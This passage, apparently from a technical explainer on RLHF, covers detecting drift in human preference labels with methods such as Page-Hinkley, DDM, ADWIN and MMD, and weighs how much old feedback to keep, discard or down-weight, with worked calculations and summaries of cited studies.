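| Preferences between anchors reverse more often than noise would explain | Changed priorities or new guidelines | Look for a common direction, such as towards shorter answers, and compare the dates with changes to the guidelines |
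| Scores change when new raters join | Different raters, or a real change in the answers | Have old and new raters judge the same answers |
| The reward model strongly favours a new policy, but users do not | Answers on which the reward model is unreliable, or outdated priorities in its training data | Collect new labels on the new policy's answers, and have people judge old pairs again |

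## How do drift detectors work on a stream of human labels?

A drift detector monitors a sequence of numbers and raises an alarm when their average seems to have changed. For human labels, the natural sequence to monitor is the reward model's mistakes. When a newly labelled pair arrives, the developer checks which answer the current reward model prefers and records 0 if the rater agreed and 1 if not. The pair joins the training data only after this check, because a reward model can memorise labels it has trained on. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, point out that this method works even if labels arrive for only some of the examples.

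Suppose a reward model wrongly predicts 28% of raters' choices over 2,000 pairs, and then its error rate rises to 38%. The delays below assume that errors occur at exactly these rates, so a real alarm could come earlier or later.

### The Page-Hinkley test

The Page-Hinkley test adds up how far each result lies above the average so far. After each label, it computes

new sum = old sum + (error − average error so far − slack),

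where the error is 0 or 1 and the slack is a small allowance for harmless changes. The test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold. While the error rate is stable, the slack pulls the sum slowly downwards. When errors become more common, the sum climbs.

CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, sets the slack to 0.005 and the threshold to 50 by default. In the example, each new label at first adds an average of 0.38 − 0.28 − 0.005 = 0.095 to the sum. The sum then climbs more slowly because the new errors also raise the average that is subtracted. If the sum starts from its lowest point, the alarm comes after about 610 labels. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but lengthen the delay.

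### DDM

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection*, compares the error rate with its own best value. After i labels with an error rate of p, the standard deviation of that rate is

s = √(p(1 − p) / i).

DDM stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches the stored p plus two of the stored standard deviations, and an alarm when it reaches the stored p plus three. After an alarm, it fits a new model to the examples that arrived since the warning.

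After 2,000 labels with a 28% error rate, s is about 0.01, so the alarm level is about 31%. The warning comes roughly 235 labels after the change, and the alarm after about 530. With 20,000 earlier labels, the alarm would take nearly 1,400 labels. This is because p is calculated over the whole history, so new errors barely change it.

A long history caused the same problem when Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues applied the Page-Hinkley test to running estimates of the error rate. They tried two learning algorithms on each of four artificial streams. When the estimate used the whole history, the test missed the change in seven of the eight cases. When the estimate used only the latest 1,000 examples, the test detected the change in every case, after an average of 725 to 3,765 examples. Monitoring the ratio of a short-term error rate to a long-term one reduced most delays to a few hundred examples,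 but caused some false alarms and missed changes.

DDM's original tests were also easier than the RLHF problem. In six of the eight artificial streams, every correct answer reversed at the moment of change, which is far more drastic than a gradual shift in raters' priorities. DDM raised no alarm on census data from a single point in time, where no drift should exist.

### ADWIN

Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), from Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, does not need a fixed window length. It keeps a window of recent results and considers every way to split it into an older part of n0 results and a newer part of n1. If the two averages differ by more than

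√( ½ × (1/n0 + 1/n1) × ln(4n / δ) ),

ADWIN drops the older part of its window after the error rate changes and lets the window grow while the rate is stable. Here n is n0 + n1, and δ limits the probability of a false alarm at any one step.

With δ at 0.05 and 2,000 earlier labels, ADWIN would need about 890 new labels to detect the example's 10-point fall. If there were equal numbers of earlier and new labels, it would need about 1,220 of each.

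### Why ADWIN needs so many labels

An ordinary two-sample test is much less demanding. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level, it needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.72 × 0.28 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.10² ≈ 343 labels on each side.

The figures of 343 and 1,220 are not quite comparable. With 1,220 labels on each side, ADWIN's bound is exactly 10 points, and a true gap of 10 points will by chance measure less than that about half the time. The table compares both methods on the same basis.

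| Method | Labels per side for a 50% chance of an alarm | Labels per side for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test of one split | 170 | 340 |
| Hoeffding's bound on one split | 440 | 700 |
| ADWIN's basic bound, covering every split | 1,220 | 1,680 |

Part of the difference arises because ADWIN's basic bound relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any results between 0 and 1 and any sample size but ignores how much the results vary. The ordinary test uses that variance and assumes a sample large enough for a normal approximation. The rest comes from searching for the moment of change. A window of 2,440 labels has over 2,400 possible splits, and some will show a large gap by luck, so ADWIN divides δ by the window length.

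In practice, ADWIN usually uses a tighter bound that accounts for the variance and corrects less for the number of splits. At the same δ, this version has a 50% chance of raising an alarm with about 640 labels on each side of the split.

RLHF developers often know when a change could have happened, because policies and guidelines change on known dates. They can use an ordinary statistical test to compare the labels from before and after such a date. ADWIN is more useful when labels arrive continuously and the change could come at any time, as with thumbs-up ratings from users.

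### Alarms that need no labels

A developer can also compare the answers themselves, before anyone has judged them. One method is a kernel two-sample test. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a function called a kernel measures how similar two embeddings are. The test then computes the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity of two old answers + average similarity of two new answers − 2 × average similarity of an old answer and a new one.

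If these averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 1.00 = 0.18. To test whether chance could produce such a value, the developer pools the old and new answers, repeatedly splits them at random and recomputes the result each time. The original result is significant at the 5% level if it is higher than 95% of the recomputed ones.

The MMD test can detect covariate shift but not concept drift, because its formula contains no labels. If raters reversed every preference overnight, MMD² would stay the same until training on the new labels changed the policy's answers, and the test would then be detecting covariate shift.

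Each round of RLHF changes the model's answers, so a drift test with enough data will nearly always raise an alarm. The size of the difference is more informative than the alarm, because it can be used to find the new answers least like the labelled ones, so that people can judge those first.

A large shift in the data may also do no harm. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) examined a dataset of 590,000 card transactions in which 190 of 428 features had clearly changed by the second half. A fraud detector trained on the earlier data did not consistently get worse.

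*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) presents another label-free method, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of an agent's states into another. It is designed to detect changes in the environment while the agent's policy stays fixed. During RLHF, a policy update would change the sequences too. The method also ignores rewards, so it would miss a change in people's judgments.

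### One fall in accuracy, several causes

Detectors that use labels can react to concept drift, but they react to other changes as well. The same fall from 72% to 62% could have any of these causes:

| What changed | How accuracy falls to 62% | A frozen model's accuracy on the anchor set |
|---|---|---|
| The pairs became harder | Close pairs rise from 40% to 90% of the total. The model is right on 60% of close pairs and 80% of clear ones | Stays the same |
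| Raters' preferences changed | Raters reverse their preference on a typical 23% of pairs | Falls |
| Raters became careless | Raters choose at random on 45% of pairs | Falls |

The first cause is likely whenever training succeeds, since good answers are harder to tell apart. The reward model's confidence offers a partial check. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each prediction has a probability, so the average probability of the predicted winner is the reward model's expected accuracy. If that average also falls from 72% to 62%, the pairs have probably become closer. If it stays at 72%, something else has gone wrong, though the reward model may just be overconfident about unfamiliar answers.

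An accuracy alarm may reveal little. In Meta's chatbot data, the September reward model's accuracy fell 15 points on the next batch, a drop that ADWIN's basic bound could flag with only about 480 labels on each side of the split. The next two reward models were also much less accurate on the batches that followed them. With enough labels, the alarm would have gone off every time, even though one later model fitted all the batches.

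The developer can remove this ambiguity by running the same detector on labels from an anchor set. A reward model frozen at the start makes one prediction for each anchor pair, and the developer records whether each repeat judgment of that pair agrees with the stored prediction. The pairs and predictions never change, so a lasting rise in disagreement must come from the judgments. If the detector raises an alarm on new pairs but a well-powered test on the anchors finds no change, the likely cause is new answers or prompts, though standards may also have changed for kinds of answers that the anchor set lacks.

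An anchor alarm can go off because raters' preferences have changed or because raters have become careless. Asking them to repeat judgments within a few days can separate the two causes, because only careless raters would contradict themselves more often. A detector can also miss changes that cancel out, if raters move towards the frozen model's predictions on some pairs and away from them on others.

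Comparing new pairs with similar old ones may cost less than using exact repeats, but real drift would be hard to find because the same person often scores similar prompts differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that a typical PRISM participant's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the similar prompts they had rated.

### Few labels, late labels and repeated tests

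Drift detectors work poorly when labels are scarce. With 150 labels on each side of a possible change point, ADWIN's basic bound is 26 percentage points, so accuracy would have to fall from 72% to 46% to trigger it. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) reports a similar weakness in detectors used with forecasts of computing demand. On four streams of 300 observations, each with a different kind of drift, ADWIN and DDM never raised an alarm, and Page-Hinkley raised one per stream.

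This matters most for anchor sets, which should be only a small part of raters' work. If 5% of labels go to anchors, collecting 343 anchor labels takes nearly 7,000 labels in total, and collecting the 1,220 that ADWIN needs takes more than 24,000. A test between rounds is therefore more realistic for most anchor sets.

Slow drift is even harder to detect. With 1,000 anchor labels a month and drift as fast as on Chatbot Arena (1.71 points a month), ADWIN with its basic bound would take about seven months to detect the change, which would total 12 points by then. A straight line fitted to the same labels could show a significant trend after about three months. Chen and colleagues measured the drift with regression, a method that suits gradual change better than a search for a sudden break.

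Late labels delay drift alarms and can also cause false ones. If raters take longer over close pairs, the first labels to arrive will come mostly from easy pairs, and the reward model's accuracy will appear to fall as the rest come in. Developers can avoid this by waiting until a batch is complete before checking it for drift. They should also save each prediction when the pair goes out for labelling, because the reward model may have changed by the time the label returns.

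Changes in prompts cause a similar problem. If a project moves from casual questions to programming, accuracy may fall because programming answers are harder to judge. Running a separate detector for each kind of prompt would avoid this, but with ten detectors, each would receive only about a tenth of the labels, and any of them could raise a false alarm.

Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Testing each round at 0.25% would keep the overall risk below 5%, but it would raise the number of labels needed on each side from 343 to about 650. DDM makes no such correction, although it checks its limits after every label. ADWIN corrects for the many splits within a window, but its guarantee covers only one step at a time.

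Raters can also change during a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who each labelled 200 small images in a row and found 18 whose accuracy was more than 10 points lower in the second half. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that such temporary changes also distort preference labels and carry over into the reward model. If anchor pairs always came at the end of a session, tiredness could look like drift, so developers should spread the pairs throughout the session.

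### Has anyone tested a detector on preference labels?

No published study appears to have tested Page-Hinkley, DDM or ADWIN on human preference labels from RLHF. The delays above come from the formulas, and nobody has checked how often these detectors raise false alarms on real raters' labels.

The closest experiment is by Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*. Their system chooses which of several AI models' answers to show each user, and learns from the user's rating. It tracks its own prediction errors for each user:

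new tracker value = 0.3 × old value + 0.7 × latest error.

When the latest error exceeds the tracker's value, the system increases its uncertainty estimate for similar predictions and tries more alternatives. Tests used ratings from PRISM's 1,500 participants and simulated drift by reversing some users' preferences, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. Under moderate drift, the system scored 4.0 points higher than one that always chose the answer with the highest predicted rating. When preferences were stable, the two performed about equally well.

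The researchers prove that the tracker reaches at least half of the new error level after a single rating, but the proof assumes that every error after the change is large. A tracker that gives 70% of the weight to one rating will also jump when someone gives an odd score. The system increases its uncertainty in about 40% of interactions. That may be harmless when the only response is to try another answer, but it would be far too often for an alarm that a developer has to investigate. The drift was also artificial, so the results do not show how well the tracker would handle real changes in people's standards.

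*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper on AI assistants that adapt to their users, uses a language model to detect drift. The model reads users' written feedback and answers yes or no to whether it describes a changed preference, such as "I used to like X, but now I prefer Y". This could help where people explain their choices, but it would miss changes they do not mention or notice.

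Statisticians have also developed methods that search a complete record of comparisons for the dates of sudden changes. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022) did this for the Bradley-Terry model in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*. Han and Lee (2024), in *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, added measured features of the items, so that

score of an item = its own constant + sum of (weight × feature).

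Their algorithm divides the record into periods and fits separate constants and weights to each. An extra period has to improve the fit enough to justify the added parameters. They tested the method on simulated data and NBA games.

This idea could suit RLHF because a change in the weights represents a change in raters' priorities. If the features were accuracy and length, the method could find the date when raters began to care less about length. It would not need repeated pairs, but if the features left out something raters cared about, it could report a new priority when only the kind of answer had changed. The constants are also a problem because most AI answers appear in only one comparison, while NBA teams play each other many times. A developer would probably have to drop the constants and rely on the features alone.

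### When should an alarm trigger retraining?

Dasari compared three rules for when to retrain a model: on a fixed schedule, when recent errors pass a threshold, or when ADWIN raises an alarm. Each rule was limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The table shows the average accuracy on artificial data after drift began, for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

| Type of drift | Fixed schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN | No retraining |
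|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Recurring | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did best under sudden and gradual drift. The error threshold used 66% to 77% of its retrainings on noise before the drift began. ADWIN retrained too little under gradual drift, using only 30% of its allowance. The alarm-based rules did slightly better when the data switched back and forth between two patterns, but the difference could be due to chance.

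When the model also learned a little from every new example, the choice of rule made almost no difference. These results come from a simple linear model that received each label immediately, so they are only a rough guide to large reward models.

In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) trained an algorithm to decide when to update a flight-delay predictor. It updated the predictor in 1.6% of time periods, compared with 9.9% under a fixed schedule, and achieved a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall (0.207 against 0.172). Delaying the labels by up to ten batches did not lower the score. However, when both outcomes counted equally, the predictor's accuracy was about 51% under either rule, which is close to chance, so it had learned little that better-timed updates could preserve.

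Developers who run RLHF in rounds usually retrain the reward model after every batch, so an alarm is more useful to them as a reason to investigate before optimising the policy further than as a signal to retrain. Even a real fall in the reward model's accuracy may not matter much for the policy, since Liu and colleagues report that accuracy can be a poor guide to how useful a reward model is in training.

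## When does discarding old feedback help?

Discarding old feedback helps when outdated labels would cause more error than the extra noise from having fewer labels. Old labels make an estimate less noisy by increasing the sample size, but under concept drift they also bias it towards what people used to think. A developer who finds or suspects drift must weigh these effects when deciding how much stored feedback to drop.

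### A calculation with four batches

Suppose a developer wants to know how strongly raters now prefer detailed answers to brief ones. If detailed answers win a share p of comparisons, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). This is the reward difference r1 − r2 in the Bradley-Terry model, and it equals 0 when p is 50%. The developer has four batches of 500 comparisons, and the true log-odds rise by d from each batch to the next.

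When p is near 50%, an estimate from m labels has a variance of 1 / (m · p(1 − p)), or about 4/m. Its expected squared error is this variance plus the square of its bias.

If the developer keeps all four batches, the variance is 4/2,000 = 0.002. The batches lag behind the current value by 0, d, 2d and 3d, an average of 1.5d, so the squared error is 0.002 + 2.25d². The table compares this with three alternatives. Discounting by half per batch weights the batches at 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%, from newest to oldest.

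| Rule | Variance | Bias | Squared error, d = 0 | Squared error, d = 0.05 | Squared error, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all four batches | 0.0020 | 1.5d | **0.0020** | 0.0076 | 0.2045 |
| Keep the latest two | 0.0040 | 0.5d | 0.0040 | 0.0046 | 0.0265 |
| Keep the latest one | 0.0080 | 0 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 | **0.0080** |
| Discount by half per batch | 0.0030 | 0.73d | 0.0030 | **0.0044** | 0.0514 |

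Without drift, keeping all the feedback gives a quarter of the error of keeping only the latest batch. At a drift of 0.05, just over one percentage point per batch, discounting older feedback is already the best choice, though only slightly better than keeping two batches. At a drift of 0.3, about seven points per batch, a developer who keeps everything would estimate that detailed answers win 39% of comparisons when they now win 50%.

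Among these four rules, keeping all the feedback works best up to a drift of about 0.024 per batch, and discounting older feedback works best from there to 0.058. Using only the latest two batches works best up to 0.126, and using only the latest batch works best beyond that.

### How long should the window be?

For a window of K batches with n labels each, where v is the variance per label,

squared error = v / (nK) + d²(K − 1)² / 4.

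For long windows, K − 1 is close to K. Making that substitution and setting the derivative to zero gives

best K ≈ cube root of 2v / (n × d²).

With v = 4 and n = 500, the rule gives a window of 5.4 batches at a drift of 0.01 and 1.9 at a drift of 0.05. The best whole-number windows under the full formula are six and two batches. At a drift of 0.3, the result is below one, so the developer should keep only the latest batch. The cube root makes the window less sensitive to drift, so doubling the drift shortens it by only 37%.

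On Chatbot Arena, the log-odds of a "both are bad" vote on unchanged pairs of models rose by about 0.12 a month. A developer estimating a rate that drifts this fast from 500 ratings a month would get the most accurate estimate by using only the latest two months of ratings. With 50,000 ratings a month, using only the latest month would be better.

Whether discarding old feedback helps depends on how many labels are relevant to a given type of prompt. A batch of 50,000 comparisons may include only a few hundred about medical advice, so the window of recent feedback that works best for common prompts can be too short for rare ones.

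Dropping an older batch of feedback can reduce error even when the drift is too small for a test to detect reliably. If each batch has n labels with variance v, and the true mean shifts by d between the latest two batches, pooling them gives an expected squared error of v/(2n) + d²/4, while the latest batch alone gives v/n. Dropping the older batch therefore helps once d exceeds √(2v/n), which is also the standard error of the measured difference between the batches. A test at the 5% level needs a measured difference of about twice this standard error, and the true drift must be about 2.8 times the standard error for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 500 labels per batch, dropping the older one starts to help at a drift of about 3 percentage points, but a test reliably detects only drifts of about 9 points or more, so a test that finds no drift is a weak reason to keep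 the older batch.

### Windows that set their own length

A fixed window requires a guess about the speed of drift. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, avoid this by growing the window from the newest label backwards:

1. Start with a window of r = 1 label.
2. Compare the estimate from the latest r labels with the estimate from the latest 2r.
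3. If they differ by no more than four times a bound on the noise, double the window and repeat.
4. Otherwise, stop and use the latest r labels.

ADWIN works in the opposite direction, shortening a long window. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with high probability, their method's error stays within a constant factor of the best guarantee possible with advance knowledge of the drift.

That constant matters in practice. In the example with d = 0.3, we can apply the rule to whole batches, using the standard error as the noise bound. The estimates from one batch and from two differ by 0.15 on average, which is below the limit of 0.36, so the window grows to two batches. The estimates from two and from four differ by 0.30, which is above the new limit of 0.25, so the window usually stops at two. This avoids the worst choice, but the squared error of 0.0265 is still more than three times that of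 the latest batch alone.

The theory also covers classifiers trained on the latest r examples. The noise is at most about √(ν/r) and the error from drift is at most about rΔ, where ν (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the classifier is and Δ is an upper limit on the change from one example to the next. Balancing these bounds gives a best window of about the cube root of ν/Δ², so a more flexible model needs a longer window. The bounds are too loose to set the window for a large neural network, but they suggest that a reward model needs more history than a single average does.

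### What the calculation leaves out

The four-batch calculation ignores covariate shift by treating old and new comparisons as equally informative about the quantity of interest. It also assumes drift is steady and always in the same direction. If each step is instead equally likely to go up or down, the expected squared bias from keeping all four batches falls from 2.25d² to 0.875d².

Covariate shift can make old labels harmful even when d is zero. Suppose people prefer 200-word answers, and like an answer less the further it is from that length. The early policy wrote up to 200 words, and the current one writes between 200 and 400. A reward model that can only fit a straight line would learn from labels on the early answers that longer is better, and from labels on the current ones that shorter is better. If it were fitted to equal numbers of both, it would score all lengths the same.

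Every label in this example is correct, but the old ones keep the reward model from fitting the preferences that the current policy needs to learn. Discarding them would help, as would using a reward model that can fit a curve. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes reward over-optimisation, where a policy's scores rise while its true quality falls, to this combination of covariate shift and a reward model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly.

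Old conditions can also return. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with changes in a simulated environment, not in human labels. Small permanent changes did not justify discarding old data, but a large one did. As earlier conditions returned more often, the effect of favouring recent data went from a gain of 146 points of reward to a loss of 287. By analogy, a developer who expects to restore an earlier guideline should archive the labels collected under it.

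### The window in the first Atari experiments

Christiano and colleagues generally fitted their reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, but in their Atari experiments they kept only the latest 3,000 labels. By the end of a run with 5,500 human labels, they had therefore dropped the oldest 2,500, including the 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy.

The researchers wanted new labels to have enough influence once the total became large, because those labels might come from a different distribution, which is a concern about covariate shift. They used the same window of recent labels when a program with a fixed standard did the judging, so outdated standards could not have been the problem there. These runs show that discarding is an old practice, but they don't show whether it helped, because the researchers did not report comparing the window with the full history.

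### Labelling behaviour near the current policy

When the problem is covariate shift, a label's age is only a rough guide to its usefulness, because the policy may barely change over several rounds or change completely in one. A developer can instead discard feedback based on how far it is from the current policy's behavior, for example by dropping answers that the policy would almost never give. This does not protect against concept drift, because an answer that the policy still gives can have an outdated label.

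Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to choosing what to label next. Many systems request labels for the pairs of behaviours on which several reward models' predictions differ most. They found that these pairs often came from behaviour the current policy was unlikely to repeat, so the labels did little to improve that policy.

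Their method, QPA, picks pairs at random from the policy's most recent runs, usually the latest 10. They compared it with PEBBLE, which chose pairs by disagreement from a larger store of runs, and with SURF, which extends PEBBLE by adding labels from its own reward model. A program that knew the true reward judged the pairs. The table shows average results over five runs, as a score for the first three tasks and a success rate for the last.

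| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah robot, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Robot arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three methods in all 15 combinations of task and label count, but the runs varied widely and some of the differences were small. On the door task, the averages for QPA and PEBBLE were 5 points apart, while the standard deviation was 15 points for QPA and 40 for PEBBLE.

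QPA also draws half of the policy's training data from recent runs and cuts each labelled pair into many shorter ones. Choosing recent pairs still helped when the researchers added only that change to PEBBLE on three tasks. Performance fell when they took 20% or 50% of QPA's pairs from the whole history instead. QPA also learned more than PEBBLE from 100 real preferences given by two people on the cheetah task.

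These results support collecting new labels near the current policy. QPA keeps every label and continues to train the reward model on it, so the results don't support deleting old ones.

A bound in the paper helps explain the advantage. If the reward model is wrong by ε on average over the current policy's behaviour, the estimate of that policy's long-run value is wrong by at most the error in learning the values plus ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Errors about behaviour the policy never shows do not affect the bound. However, the bound only covers how well the system evaluates its current policy. To improve, the policy has to try different behaviour, and the reward model needs to be accurate on that behaviour too.

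### What training only on fresh labels gives up

A developer who uses only the latest batch has fewer labels and can also lose the evidence against old failures. Suppose 20% of the first policy's answers cite sources that don't exist, and raters reject them. By round 4, training has reduced the rate to 0.1%. A batch of 500 comparisons contains 1,000 answers, so the first batch has about 200 examples of the fault and the fourth has about one. A reward model fitted only to the fourth batch is trained on almost no evidence that invented sources are bad, so further training of the policy could bring them back.

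Raters are unlikely to start liking invented sources, so labels that penalize them should stay valid even if standards rise. A developer could exempt known failures from the window and have people judge a few of them again each round. If ratings behave like advantages, as the dog-training study proposed, old criticism may also be worth keeping longer than old praise, because it stays negative as the policy improves.

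*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that DPO on pairs of answers from the current policy was not always effective. It argues that the diversity and quality of the answers matter as well as their closeness to the current policy.

How much old feedback to keep may depend on what the labels train. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026), replacing the current round's preference data with data from earlier rounds lowered the performance of teams of language models on two tasks. This happened both with a method that uses a reward model and with one based on DPO.

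The same study also varied how much data from earlier rounds counted, from 0 (only the current round) to 1 (all rounds equally). The reward-model method did best above 0.5 in all four domains, while the DPO method did best between 0 and 0.2 in most of them. This fits the Llama 3 team's choice to use a longer history for its reward model than for DPO. A reward model is used to score many kinds of answers, whereas DPO changes the policy directly and gains more from examples of the best current answers.

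### When the policy determines what raters see

Training the reward model only on fresh labels also limits its data to responses from the current policy. If that policy has stopped giving brief answers, every new comparison is between two detailed ones, and the reward model can't learn from them that a brief answer would have been better.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this feedback loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by retraining on the policy's answers. A policy that took the response into account would maximise

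effective reward = reward model's score + steering term.

The steering term measures how retraining on an answer would change the rewards that the policy collects later. Standard iterated RLHF leaves it out. In its simplest form, for absolute scores, it is

steering term = −(score − true value) × sensitivity,

where the sensitivity is how strongly small changes in the reward model's parameters affect the answer's score. If an answer has a score of 5 but a true value of 3, the term is negative, because an accurate label would soon bring the score down. If the score is 3 and the true value is 5, the term is positive.

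Without this term, training moves the policy towards overrated answers, and the reward model then trains mostly on those. The researchers argue that this can reinforce the reward model's errors, and they call the result "alignment collapse". Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of the missing term.

In a small simulation, the policy had to find the best point in a ten-dimensional space. In each of 4,000 rounds, the reward model received five new points with their exact values. It trained on the latest 50 points, so each label lasted ten rounds. Standard training improved at first but never reached the best point, while FPO came close.

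#### Do they compare keeping with discarding?

An appendix to the revised paper does make this comparison, for standard training in the same simulation. The researchers kept the latest 1, 50 or 500 labels, or the full history, which grows to 20,000. Keeping 500 labels instead of 1 did not consistently prevent the collapse. Without FPO, standard training with the full history approached the best point. Training with a larger reward model and only the latest 50 labels also largely avoided the collapse.

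The old labels helped even though every label was exact, so noise cannot be the reason. In the four-batch calculation, old labels would be worthless if v were zero. Here they probably helped because they covered regions the policy had left, where the reward model's predictions could otherwise go wrong. A larger reward model also helped, so part of the problem was that the small one could not fit new points without making its predictions worse elsewhere.

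This is direct evidence against short windows, but only when the standard is fixed. The true value of each point never changed in the simulation, so old labels could not become wrong. It also used absolute scores and five runs per setting.

Gauthier and colleagues also tried FPO on a language model with one billion parameters, using a frozen copy of the model to judge preferences. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, FPO's answers beat those from standard training 440 times and lost 256 times, with the rest tied. This version of FPO needs the judge's true preferences while choosing answers, which a developer would not have. A version without this information won 242 times and lost 201. The experiment did not vary how long the reward model kept its labels.

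The theory assumes that the reward model's training loss has a single lowest point and curves upwards everywhere, but this assumption failed at all 81 moments the researchers checked in their simulation. In practice, the "true value" in the steering term would come from raters, so if they overrate persuasive but false answers, the term would push the policy towards those answers.

### Three labellers for a full test

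A full test of discarding would repeat the same training with three simulated labellers, whose standards change for different reasons.

| Labeller | What moves the standard | What old labels cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing | Only the effects of covariate shift |
| Moves with the calendar | Time, whatever the policy does | More as the labels age |
| Moves with the policy | The quality of the policy's recent answers | More as the policy improves |

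For each labeller, the developer would compare keeping all the feedback, keeping a fixed window of recent feedback, giving older feedback less weight, and keeping only the latest batch. Each run would start from the same policy and use the same number of labels. If the labels are comparisons, the labeller's priorities have to change, because a uniformly stricter standard would lower both responses' scores equally and leave the preference between them the same.

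Parts of this test already exist. Hu et al. and Gauthier et al. used fixed standards, while Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy simulated a standard that changes with time. For 75% of their users, they gradually replaced each rating with its opposite over three passes through the data, then kept the new ratings for seven more. They argue that real preferences also settle after a period of change. If so, the best window would be short during the change and could grow again afterwards.

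MacGlashan and colleagues simulated a labeller that gives the exact advantage of each action under the current policy, so its feedback changes as the policy does. COACH, which uses each label once, did better than TAMER in these simulations. However, the two algorithms differ in more than how long they keep labels, so the result does not isolate the effect of discarding old feedback.

A labeller whose standards rise as the policy improves also makes it harder to compare methods. A method that improves the policy faster will face a stricter labeller, so its final answers could get lower ratings than those of a worse method. The developer should therefore score every final policy by the same standard.

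A developer working with real raters would not know which kind of labeller the raters resemble. The developer could find out by freezing the policy for several rounds while the raters continue to judge its answers and an anchor set. Their judgments of the anchors will keep changing if their standards change over time regardless of the policy, but should settle if their standards follow the policy.

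## What can reweighting old feedback correct?

A window gives every label a weight of either 1 or 0. Reweighting also allows values in between, so an old label can still count, but less than a new one. A developer can set the weight by the label's age, which addresses concept drift, or by how likely the current policy is to give the labelled answers, which addresses covariate shift, but neither kind of weight addresses both problems.

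### Discounting by age

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add discounting to DPO. For each comparison, DPO computes a margin m, which grows as training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely:

m = τ × [log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))].

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the policy it started from, and τ is a positive constant. The loss for one comparison is −log sigmoid(m). Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) multiplies this loss by a power of γ, a number between 0 and 1:

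loss = sum over comparisons of γ^age × [−log sigmoid(m)].

The newest labels have an age of 0 and full weight. With γ at 0.95, a label's weight halves about every 13.5 time steps and falls to 8% of its original value after 50 steps.

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because a few labels do most of the work. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

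With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of labels. If 10,000 comparisons are spread evenly over 100 time steps and each label's weight is multiplied by γ = 0.95 at every step, the effective sample size is about 3,850, equivalent to 39 steps of equally weighted labels. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025), which applies similar weights to conversations, uses a simpler measure, the time it takes a weight to fall to 37%. Here that is 19.5 steps, half the figure from the effective sample size.

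### How much drift can discounting handle?

Son and colleagues do not assume that preferences change at a steady pace. They limit the total change with a "variation budget" B:

sum over time steps of (distance the best policy's parameters move in that step) ≤ B.

A budget of 1 allows ten moves of 0.1 or a single jump of 1. A change that later reverses counts twice.

Their theorem limits the policy's regret, which is how much reward it gives up, by today's preferences, compared with the best policy. If the developer sets γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)), where d is the number of features that describe an answer and T is the number of time steps, then the regret after n comparisons is at most of the order of

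d × √B / n^(1/4).

Doubling the total drift raises this limit by 41%. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many in standard results for fixed preferences.

The guarantee works only if the drift eventually slows. The theory assumes a roughly constant number of comparisons per time step, so n grows in proportion to T. If preferences keep drifting at the same speed, B also grows in proportion to T, and the limit rises with more data instead of falling. The theorem also assumes that B is known, and it covers only policies that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features.

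### What happened in simulated drifts

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on artificial data with eight features and 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The simulated preferences favoured half of the features for 33 steps, moved gradually to the other half over the next 33, and then stayed there. The total movement is about 3.1, so the theorem's formula gives a γ of about 0.94. But NS-DPO predicted over 80% of current preferences with any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, and ordinary DPO did clearly worse.

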